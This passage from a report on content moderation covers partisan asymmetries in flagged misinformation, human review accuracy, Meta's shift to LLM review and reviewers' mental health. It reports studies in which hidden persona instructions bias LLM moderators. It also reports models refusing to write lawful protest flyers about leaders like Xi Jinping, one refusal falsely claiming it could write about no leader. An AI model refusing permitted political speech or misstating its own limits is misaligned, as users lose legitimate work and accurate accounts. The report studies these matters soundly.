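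Rating a whole site is also a crude substitute for checking a claim. This method would rate the *Chicago Tribune*'s misleading headline about the vaccinated doctor as high-quality news and an accurate story on Before It's News as low-quality. If one side misleads people mostly by using respectable newspapers selectively, the method will miss it.

The timing may also have mattered. Reason points out that Trump's supporters were naturally more likely to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats shared more of the dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. But the researchers found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023. One was a survey experiment in 16 countries, in which conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19.

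The gap between the parties can still change over time. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9% of Republican politicians' links in 2016–18 and 11.3% in 2020–22, according to one of two databases of site quality. The Democrats' share stayed below 1%. A filter that judged links by their source would have flagged a growing share of Republicans' links even with the same settings.

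### Which party's posts receive community notes

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), judged individual posts instead of sites. It used community notes, which X's users write and rate. A note appears on a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The researchers took English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mainly from the accounts that person followed.

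| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 13,658 notes that were rated helpful, 2.3 times the 5,911 on Democrats' posts. This gap was wider than the one among all proposed notes. If left-leaning users had simply been attacking Republicans with weak notes, the gap should have narrowed, because conservative raters should have rejected those notes. The system does seem to reject partisan attacks, since users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 were rated helpful.

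The exact ratio depends on how the researchers identified each user's party. They combined two methods and used an LLM to settle disagreements. Used alone, the methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts, so the number of posts doesn't explain why Republicans received more notes. But note writers probably look for posts that are spreading widely, and a sample of all posts can't show which party wrote more of those. If Republicans did, they would attract more notes even if both parties' posts were false equally often. The 2.3 figure isn't adjusted for follower numbers or topic. Renault and colleagues adjusted for both when they compared how often raters found a proposed note helpful, and the difference between the parties remained.

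The gap in penalties between the parties also depends on which subjects users write about and which subjects a rule covers. Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes about health, but 64% of those about the economy. If a filter's verdicts matched the notes, a rule covering only health would penalise Republicans 4.5 times as often as Democrats, and one covering only the economy 1.8 times as often, though every verdict under both rules might be correct.

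A conservative could therefore accept the study and still ask why platforms have written detailed rules about vaccines but not about misleading economic statistics. Platforms may have a good reason, since false medical advice can kill people. But choosing which topics get detailed rules is a decision about priorities, and equal error rates can't show that the decision was politically neutral.

Neither study tested a filter. To test one for political bias, researchers would need posts that a politically mixed group had judged false, and would check whether the filter flagged the same share from each party. They would then repeat the check with posts the group had judged true.

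### Conservatives, minorities and dissidents

Conservatives have long complained that left-leaning moderators apply a double standard. In an October 2024 debate, J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, accused big technology companies of silencing their fellow citizens. Both studies weaken the double-standard complaint when it relies on counts of suspensions or flags.

They do much less to answer a complaint about the rules themselves. Facebook, for example, banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. If conservatives made that claim more often than liberals did, a filter that applied the ban equally to everyone would still have silenced more conservatives, over a question that investigators had not settled.

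David Rand, an author of both studies, argues that unequal suspensions are poor evidence of bias when the groups behave differently. He says the same would be true if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019, and found that liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. A filter for toxic language could therefore flag more of what liberals share, while a filter for low-quality news flags more of what conservatives share. The classifier may also have scored some angry but legitimate criticism as toxic, so Rand's caution about inferring bias from a difference applies in both directions.

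Minorities and dissidents have a different complaint, that filters wrongly remove their acceptable posts more often than other people's. Evidence that platforms remove legitimate Arabic posts as terrorist content gives this claim some direct support. These groups may also find it harder to get a faulty filter corrected. A major US party can hold congressional hearings about its treatment, while Syrian refugees in Germany mostly have to rely on the appeals form.

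All these complaints could be true of the same platform. It might enforce its misinformation rule evenly and still flag more conservatives because they break the rule more often. It might also have shown a liberal bias in choosing which topics the rule covers, and its terrorism filter might make more mistakes in Arabic.

### Giving a language model political views

With LLMs, researchers can test bias more directly by changing a model's apparent politics and leaving everything else the same. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models each answer a political questionnaire while impersonating thousands of invented characters. For each model, they selected 400 characters whose answers were politically extreme. The model then played these characters while deciding whether posts were hateful.

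The characters made almost no difference to accuracy on 10,000 general statements. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, scored 78.0% without a character and averaged 78.3% with one. But it flagged 36.7% of the statements when playing libertarian-left characters and 31.5% when playing authoritarian-right ones.

This difference barely showed in the accuracy scores because some of the additional flags were correct. Judging from the precision figures, the left-wing characters made about 520 more flags per 10,000 statements, of which roughly 210 were correct and 310 were wrong. That is a net increase of about 100 mistakes, which lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

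The next test used 688 Reddit posts that human labellers had judged hateful towards political groups. The table shows how many posts Llama 3.1 70B flagged for four of these groups.

| Group attacked in the post | Flagged by left-wing characters | Flagged by right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

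The characters were better at recognising hatred of their own side. A mid-sized model from another company, Qwen 2.5 32B, behaved similarly, but the smallest Llama model's left-wing characters flagged more posts whichever group was the target. Every post in this test was labelled hateful, so the results can't show whether the characters would also have flagged fair criticism.

The experiment by Civelli and colleagues shows that a few sentences of hidden instructions can politically bias an LLM filter, and that a company looking only at overall accuracy on general posts could easily miss the change. Measuring recall separately for attacks on each party would reveal it. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary LLM filters are partisan, because it deliberately used extreme political characters that no sensible company would assign to its moderation software.

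Models may also show political bias without being given a character. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them international disputes, and the models usually took a side. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported China's government on all five questions about its policies, while most of the others opposed it. When the countries in a dispute had different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. If moderation worked the same way, a post about the disputed Aegean islands might get different verdicts in Greek and Turkish, but the researchers asked only for opinions and did not test verdicts on posts.

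### Refusing to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

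The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones, although every request came from Australia, where such flyers are legal. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. One refusal contained the false claim that the model could not make such a flyer about Xi "or any other political leader".

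Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter regardless of the kind of government involved, so the gap isn't inevitable. The Board couldn't determine its cause. Local laws probably don't fully explain it, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech. Some models may be refusing requests because the subject is contentious. Developers have released newer models since the test.

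The study tested what models would write rather than how they would moderate, and a model that won't write a protest flyer might still leave up somebody else's. Some of the reluctance may come from concern for the user's safety. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. It isn't clear how this caution would affect a model's decision about a post that somebody has already published.

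Still, a pattern learned in training could affect both tasks. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same flyer with different leaders' names and comparing how often it is flagged. Until they do, the idea that LLM filters silence dissidents is plausible but has less direct support than the claim about Arabic posts.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, published a draft policy on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The FTC (2026) argues that this could deceive customers who expect objective and accurate answers. Its example, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developer sees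 as "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its model's aims in a way that customers were likely to notice.

The concern has some basis, because users can't see a model's hidden instructions, and Civelli and colleagues showed how much these can change its verdicts. But Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts this speculation with the Oversight Board's measurements, which he thinks deserve more attention.

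Others object to the government's role. *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (Free Press, 2026) calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

The proposal concerns chatbots' answers, but enforcing it would raise the same problem as auditing a filter against politically biased labels. To prove that an answer was distorted, the agency would need to know the undistorted answer, which is much harder to establish for the causes of a war than for the date of a battle. The agency isn't a politically neutral judge either, since its chairman has said that the final policy should advance one of President Trump's goals. It would have a stronger case if it limited itself to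 cases in which a company's internal training instructions contradicted what the company had told its customers, because investigators could compare the two without deciding which political view was right.

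## Sending flagged posts to human reviewers

If a platform sends flagged posts to a competent reviewer instead of deleting them automatically, the reviewer will clear most of the wrong flags. But wrong flags can greatly outnumber correct ones, so a reviewer who mistakenly upholds even a small share of the wrong flags can still delete many permitted posts.

### What people add

The main argument for human review is that people can consider context. A reviewer may know that a phrase is a joke, that a photograph comes from a news agency, or that a politician always talks that way. Reviewers can also notice exceptions that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) explains that software tends to do worse on posts that differ from its training data. A new war or slang term can produce many such posts within days.

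Another argument for human review is that somebody should be answerable for the decision. The Council of Europe and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression have both called for users to have access to human review. Under the DSA, platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and can't rely on software alone. But an anonymous contractor provides only weak accountability, because the user can't question the contractor and the contractor can't change the rule. The company is much better placed to answer for a bad decision, whoever made it.

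### What one reviewer does to the numbers

In the example used to explain thresholds, a filter checked a million posts and flagged 950 that broke a rule and 9,990 that didn't. Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,940 and judges 90% of each kind correctly. The reviewer confirms 855 of the violating posts and mistakenly confirms 999 of the permitted ones. If the platform removes the 1,854 confirmed posts, 54% of its removals are still wrong.

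The reviewer still prevents 90% of the wrongful removals and raises precision from 9% to 46%, but 95 correctly flagged violations stay up. Reviewing the flagged posts at one minute each takes 182 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts. A platform the size of TikTok, with about 400 million uploads a day, would need roughly 9,000 people working every day to review the same proportion of uploads.

Human reviewers can realistically reach a 90% success rate on some kinds of content but are likely to fall short of it on others. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content.

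### Hurried decisions

Reviewers often have less than a minute to judge each post. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described a Facebook contractor in Phoenix who reviewed up to 400 items a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation in disputes between parties of unequal power, cites earlier research finding that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment.

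Halving the time per post in the example would save 91 hours. But if accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the reviewer would wrongly confirm the flags on 1,998 permitted posts instead of 999, and precision would drop to 28%. A manager with a production target would see the time saved the same day, but would learn of the extra mistakes only if users appealed or somebody audited the decisions.

It is also hard to find people who are good at this work and want to do it all day. Vargas Penagos notes that John Milton raised this problem in the 17th century, when England required a licence to publish a book. Milton argued that censors would need to be "studious, learned, and judicious", but that the job would be tedious and unpleasant.

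### When reviewers disagree

In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He compared the hangings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile.

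Over three months, Meta's software flagged the post 45 times. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts' posts extra review, so policy and subject experts also reviewed the video, and they left it up. An ordinary user who shared the same video might not have had that extra review, and the result could have depended on which reviewer saw it.

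The Oversight Board agreed with Meta's experts. The politician had named no specific targets and had included himself among the guilty, and experts told the Board that Pakistani politicians commonly use such provocative language. The outlet was also reporting the speech rather than endorsing it. But people with local knowledge don't always reach the same conclusion. On behalf of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Khan (2024) set out a case for removing the video in *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*.

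Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, found only two studies that measured how often moderators disagree, both on Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate communities. Moderators who judged the same comments disagreed on 23% of them in one study and 13% in the other. Disagreement rose to between 26% and 28% when the researchers compared the moderators' answers with what had happened to the comments.

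These figures fit the example fairly well. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will disagree on 18% of posts.

Having more than one person review a flagged post can help a great deal. The table extends the example to small panels, again assuming that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Who decides | Violating posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision | Hours of review |
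|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 855 | 999 | 46% | 182 |
| Two reviewers, who must both choose removal | 770 | 100 | 89% | 213 |
| Majority of three reviewers | 923 | 280 | 77% | 397 |

Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each removal adds 31 hours, because that person sees only the 1,854 posts the first one wanted to remove. Raising the filter's threshold to 0.90 and using one reviewer would give almost the same precision for 30 hours' work, but 50 more violations would stay up. Real panels would gain less than the table shows, because reviewers tend to struggle with the same posts, and a second reviewer won't correct the first if both misread the same joke.

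Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a system that predicts which posts a team of moderators will disagree about and recommends those for a panel vote. In a simulation using a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, where paid online workers applied a real Reddit community's rule, the system had to send 60% of cases, which would still save work, but much less.

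### Reviewers who can't read the post

Reviewers can supply context only if they understand the language. In 2022 Meta wrongly removed an Urdu-language news report about the Taliban. The post then entered a queue for finding and reversing such mistakes, but nobody looked at it again. Meta attributed this partly to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers assigned to the queue and partly to a low priority score from its software, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. Meta restored the report only after the Oversight Board chose the case.

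The shortage of Urdu-speaking reviewers was only part of the problem. Two reviewers had both wrongly found that the report broke the rules. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta's guidance did not make clear how the ban on praising terrorist groups fitted with the permission to report on them. More Urdu speakers would have increased the chance of a second look, but they might have made the same mistake following the same guidance.

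### Deferring to the software

A reviewer who knows that software has flagged a post may be reluctant to overrule the flag because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it.

Deferring to the filter could undo much of the benefit of review. Suppose the reviewer in the example accepts three flags in ten without checking them and judges the rest with the usual 90% accuracy. The platform would remove about 3,700 permitted posts instead of 999, and precision would fall from 46% to 19%. The effect is this large because most of the flags are wrong. If 95% of them were right, a reviewer who accepted them all would rarely make a mistake.

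Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of decisions that software supports, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make a faulty system seem acceptable, and let its makers blame the low-level employee who approved the result.

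Green's evidence is mostly about government, though much of the argument applies elsewhere. There is good evidence that reviewers on platforms don't simply approve every flag. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of videos each quarter that software has flagged. That figure shows they often overrule the software, but not how many wrong flags they uphold.

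A company could measure how often reviewers accept a wrong flag by putting posts with known answers in the queue. It could also hide the filter's score and mix in some posts that the filter didn't flag, so that being in the queue is weaker evidence against a post. Venire similarly hides panel members' votes from one another until they have voted. Green would go further and require government agencies to publish evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

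Automated systems can also rely on earlier human decisions. In one case described by the Oversight Board, six Instagram users reported a post that condemned somebody for "crossing all limits of 'kufr'", or disbelief in Islam. Reviewers found each time that it broke no rule. Users then reported it nine more times, and Meta automatically closed those reports because of the earlier decisions. This saves reviewers from repeating work, but further reports won't correct the earlier decisions if they were wrong.

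### Reviewers' own politics

Reviewers may also judge a post more harshly because they dislike its politics. Justin Huang and two colleagues studied more than 600 million Reddit comments and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, according to Dataconomy (2024). On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average moderator scored 62 and the average user 58. Huang said in an interview that biased moderation was not limited to any one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

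A difference in removal rates, like the one between Twitter's suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters, doesn't prove bias by itself, because people arguing with a hostile community may be ruder or go off topic more often. *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, published in Nautilus, describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence of bias. Participants whose political cause was central to their identity removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views, but only about 16% of those they found more agreeable. Participants with a weaker attachment to their cause removed about 20% of both.

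This suggests that the strength of a reviewer's commitment matters as well as the reviewer's side. Reddit's moderators are volunteers who may care a lot about their communities, and Huang says that platforms give them practically no guidelines or oversight. Paid reviewers have a rulebook and a supervisor, and usually have no personal stake in the discussion. They may therefore be less biased, but the Reddit study can't show by how much. Companies could measure their bias by giving them pairs of posts that differ only in which party they attack.

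### What a detailed rulebook gains and loses

A more detailed rulebook can make reviewers more consistent and leave less room for their politics. Green describes the same choice between rules and discretion in public services. Officials are expected to follow clear rules, which make decisions predictable, and also to use discretion to respond to the person in front of them. Discretion means trusting the judgement and morality of whoever handles the case.

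Suppose Meta had told reviewers to remove every call for officials to be hanged, except in posts by registered news outlets. Both reviewers of the Pakistani video could have applied this rule without knowing anything about Pakistani politics, and they would probably have left the video up. But they would have removed the same clip if it had been posted by a student who recorded the speech from television, and left up a real call for executions from a propaganda channel registered as a news outlet.

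More exceptions could fix these cases, but each would require judgement or another crude test, and would make the rule harder for users to understand. When the outlet posted its video, Meta's exception for "awareness raising" appeared only in internal guidance for reviewers, so the outlet could not look it up. Meta has since published the exception.

A detailed rulebook also weakens the case for employing reviewers. Reviewers are supposed to contribute knowledge that the people who wrote the rules lacked, but the more the rules specify in advance, the less that knowledge matters. An LLM can apply a precise written rule much faster. Reviewers are most valuable when they are allowed to depart from the usual answer and have time to find out whether they should. A company could reserve such decisions for a small group of specialists, as Meta did with the Pakistani video, but a person or an automated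 system first has to recognise that a case is unusual.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home. It let software remove more videos without review, accepting that some of them would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful videos online. The first four rows below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and YouTube's account, and the last is calculated from them.

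| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The share of YouTube's removals that users appealed hardly changed, but the share of appeals they won doubled. This is strong evidence that the removals became less accurate, and YouTube acknowledged that they had. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those categories more than tripled.

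The share of the extra 5.3 million removals that were mistakes could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 80%, which, as with Facebook's appeals, is too wide a range to be much use. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for most removals that no person had reviewed. Users therefore had less reason to appeal, and those who still appealed may have had unusually strong cases.

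Facebook apparently made the opposite choice and removed less. Tubefilter reported that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%, and those of child sexual abuse material by almost half. Reviewers had allowed both companies to search widely without deleting everything they found. Without enough reviewers, each company had to accept either more wrongful removals or more missed harmful posts.

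By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter (2020). He thought people were especially useful for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. But software had been the first to detect 95% of the videos removed that spring, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

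### Meta's plan to replace most human review

The software YouTube relied on in 2020 was much less capable than current LLMs, so YouTube's experience doesn't settle whether people are still needed. Meta expects to do without most of them. In March 2026 it announced that it would cut its use of outside review companies, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Meta said people would still make the most critical decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

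In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The 90% figure refers to tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff. The newspaper's sources said the switch to LLMs would save billions of dollars and was mainly a way to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better quality.

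Meta says that its newer systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people do when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. It hasn't explained what counts as a mistake. If an LLM with these advantages replaced the reviewer in the main example, precision would rise from 46% to between 50% and 53%, depending on whether the 13% refers to all mistakes, wrongful removals or the share of removals that are wrong. That would be a real improvement, and the system would be cheaper and faster. But about half the removals would still be mistakes, because most posts the filter sent for review would still be permitted ones.

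In June, some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta could not adequately measure their performance (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). Meta rejected the criticism. In November, employees told The Guardian that "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, were struggling to moderate the platforms. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one of them who called the change "a mess".

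Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of reviewers' mistakes concerned posts in widely used languages and 10% concerned posts in other languages. If the LLM made 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total would fall by 13%. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That could help speakers of languages for which Meta has few reviewers, but a system that can process a language may still misjudge posts written in it.

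Some of the evidence against the change is weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the count depends on which cases reach the group, and it doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or whether an LLM was responsible for them.

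The employees may be worried about their jobs, just as Meta has a financial interest in the results of its own tests, but the employees can also see failures that outsiders can't. Whichever side is right, one misjudgement by a single model may remove many posts, as with the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank, and asking the same model again provides little independent check.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

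The Oversight Board has broadly welcomed LLMs, partly because they could spare reviewers from seeing disturbing material. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, asked Meta for regular audits and published test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. On 1 October 2026 the Board opened an inquiry into the use of LLMs for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how well they handle less common languages, and how outsiders should audit them.

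The Board will draw on early access to Meta's new system, so its findings should be better informed than those of most outside critics. But that access is confidential, so readers may not be able to check the data behind its conclusions.

The most useful evidence would be a test in which reviewers and the LLM judged the same random sample of posts, including posts that no filter had flagged. Some reviewers would work at their normal speed without seeing the model's answer, while others would see it first, to show how much they defer to it. A separate panel that included local speakers with different politics would then decide each case without knowing who had given which verdict. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so scoring them against more of those decisions would reward them for repeating reviewers' mistakes.

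Meta would need to publish rates of wrongful removals and missed violations separately, for each language and each rule. The samples would have to be large. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts, reliably detecting that a model makes 13% fewer errors in just one language takes nearly 8,000 posts each for the reviewers and the model, or fewer if both judge the same posts. Meta should also publish the panel's own disagreements.

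The results might well support different arrangements for different posts. Suppose the LLM did better than contractors who had 30 seconds per post, but worse than Urdu speakers who had five minutes. Meta would then have good reason to replace the contractors and spend some of the savings on more Urdu speakers.

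## Harm to reviewers and pressure on their decisions

Reviewers have to look at the posts they judge, some of which show murders or the abuse of children. They also work for companies that must please advertisers and deal with governments, so their decisions may reflect what advertisers or governments want.

### Surveys of reviewers

Research on reviewers' mental health is fairly new. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) points out that few studies have followed reviewers over time, so researchers also draw on studies of emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers.

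Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 reviewers at one international company. Participants completed the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

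Earlier surveys by Spence and colleagues found higher figures, 35% and 48%. But those surveys recruited anonymous volunteers online, so nobody knows how many reviewers ignored the invitation. Reviewers traumatised by the job may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents may never have been reviewers.

The company survey has much less of this problem. If all 40 or so employees who didn't respond were well, the share with moderate to severe distress would fall to about 20%, and if they were all distressed, it would rise to about 40%. However, the survey left out anyone who had already quit. The company also moderates entertainment services, and only half the reviewers saw distressing content at least once a week.

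Reviewers who saw such content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Weekly or monthly viewers scored about the same as people who saw it less often. Daily exposure may cause distress, but people who are already distressed may also find more of what they see distressing. However, half of the 89 participants who had moved from customer support to content review said that their wellbeing had improved.

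In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 reviewers recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and almost half scored above the one for depression, though a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis. In the United States, the researchers also interviewed 19 reviewers, as well as 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing content.

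| | 19 reviewers | 26 other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 | 4 |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 | 7 |

The questionnaire indicated PTSD in five of the American reviewers, but the interviews confirmed only one case. The 26% figure for the international group may therefore be considerably too high. Interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as more severe among reviewers than among other workers, but they scored symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 reviewers qualified through their work, compared with one of the other workers, so the scoring method produced part of the gap.

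The evidence on depression is more worrying, but the difference in current mood disorders comes from three people and had disappeared three months later. Nobody had assessed the reviewers before they started the job, so some of the past depression may have begun earlier. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that reviewing causes mental illness.

### Lawsuits in the United States and Kenya

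Reviewers have also sued their employers and Facebook. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American reviewers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*. More than 11,000 people were eligible, so the average payment before legal fees was under $5,000. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court decided whether the work had made anyone ill.

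The Kenyan cases are ongoing. Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, sued in 2022, and a larger group sued in 2023. Settlement talks collapsed that October. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal arguing that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that the claimants' lawyers filed medical reports on more than 140 former reviewers in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed them with PTSD, anxiety disorders or depression. Odongo (2026) adds in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that 81% of those Kanyanya evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD. At least 40 were misusing alcohol,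 drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills.

The court papers also say that managers cut the time reviewers had for each item from 70 seconds to 50, and that reviewers earned about $2.20 an hour while those elsewhere earned $18 to $20. Meta denies having employed them. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that Meta, Sama and Majorel, a second contractor, say professionals looked after reviewers' mental health.

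In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta official and several other witnesses to appear for cross-examination in the combined case, whose larger group now has 187 petitioners. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in November, when the campaign group The Oversight Lab demanded compensation and investigations, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

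We can't use the 81% figure to estimate how common PTSD is among reviewers. People who are ill have more reason to sue, the claimants stand to gain from a diagnosis, and Kanyanya gave his evidence in support of their case. The claimants had also lost their jobs, which can cause depression and anxiety by itself. He examined them about a year after they stopped reviewing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, so other things in their lives could have affected them.

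A lawsuit can still provide good evidence that the work has badly hurt some people. Four of the Kenyan reviewers developed a fear of clusters of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies, and unemployment is unlikely to explain that symptom. The number of cases also matters. If 1,000 people had done this job in Nairobi (an invented figure) and only the claimants had become ill, the roughly 113 severe cases would still be 11% of the workforce.

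### Blurring, rotation and counselling

The simplest remedy is to make the images less vivid. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises experiments in which people felt better when they moderated blurred or grey images, and were about as accurate. In another experiment, letting people reveal parts of a blurred image as needed reduced their distress further.

*Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) warns that blurring can also hide what a reviewer needs to see. In a photograph of a man with an ISIS flag, the news agency's name in the corner might be the only sign that the picture is journalism. Letting reviewers uncover part of the image should help, but a reviewer with 50 seconds to decide may not look for the name.

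Rotation moves people from graphic content to other work for part of the day or week. Gauthier and colleagues recommend it along with limits on exposure, but they didn't test either one. They found no clear link between distress and hours spent on disturbing content. This is only weak evidence against limits, because most participants already spent four hours a day or less on such content.

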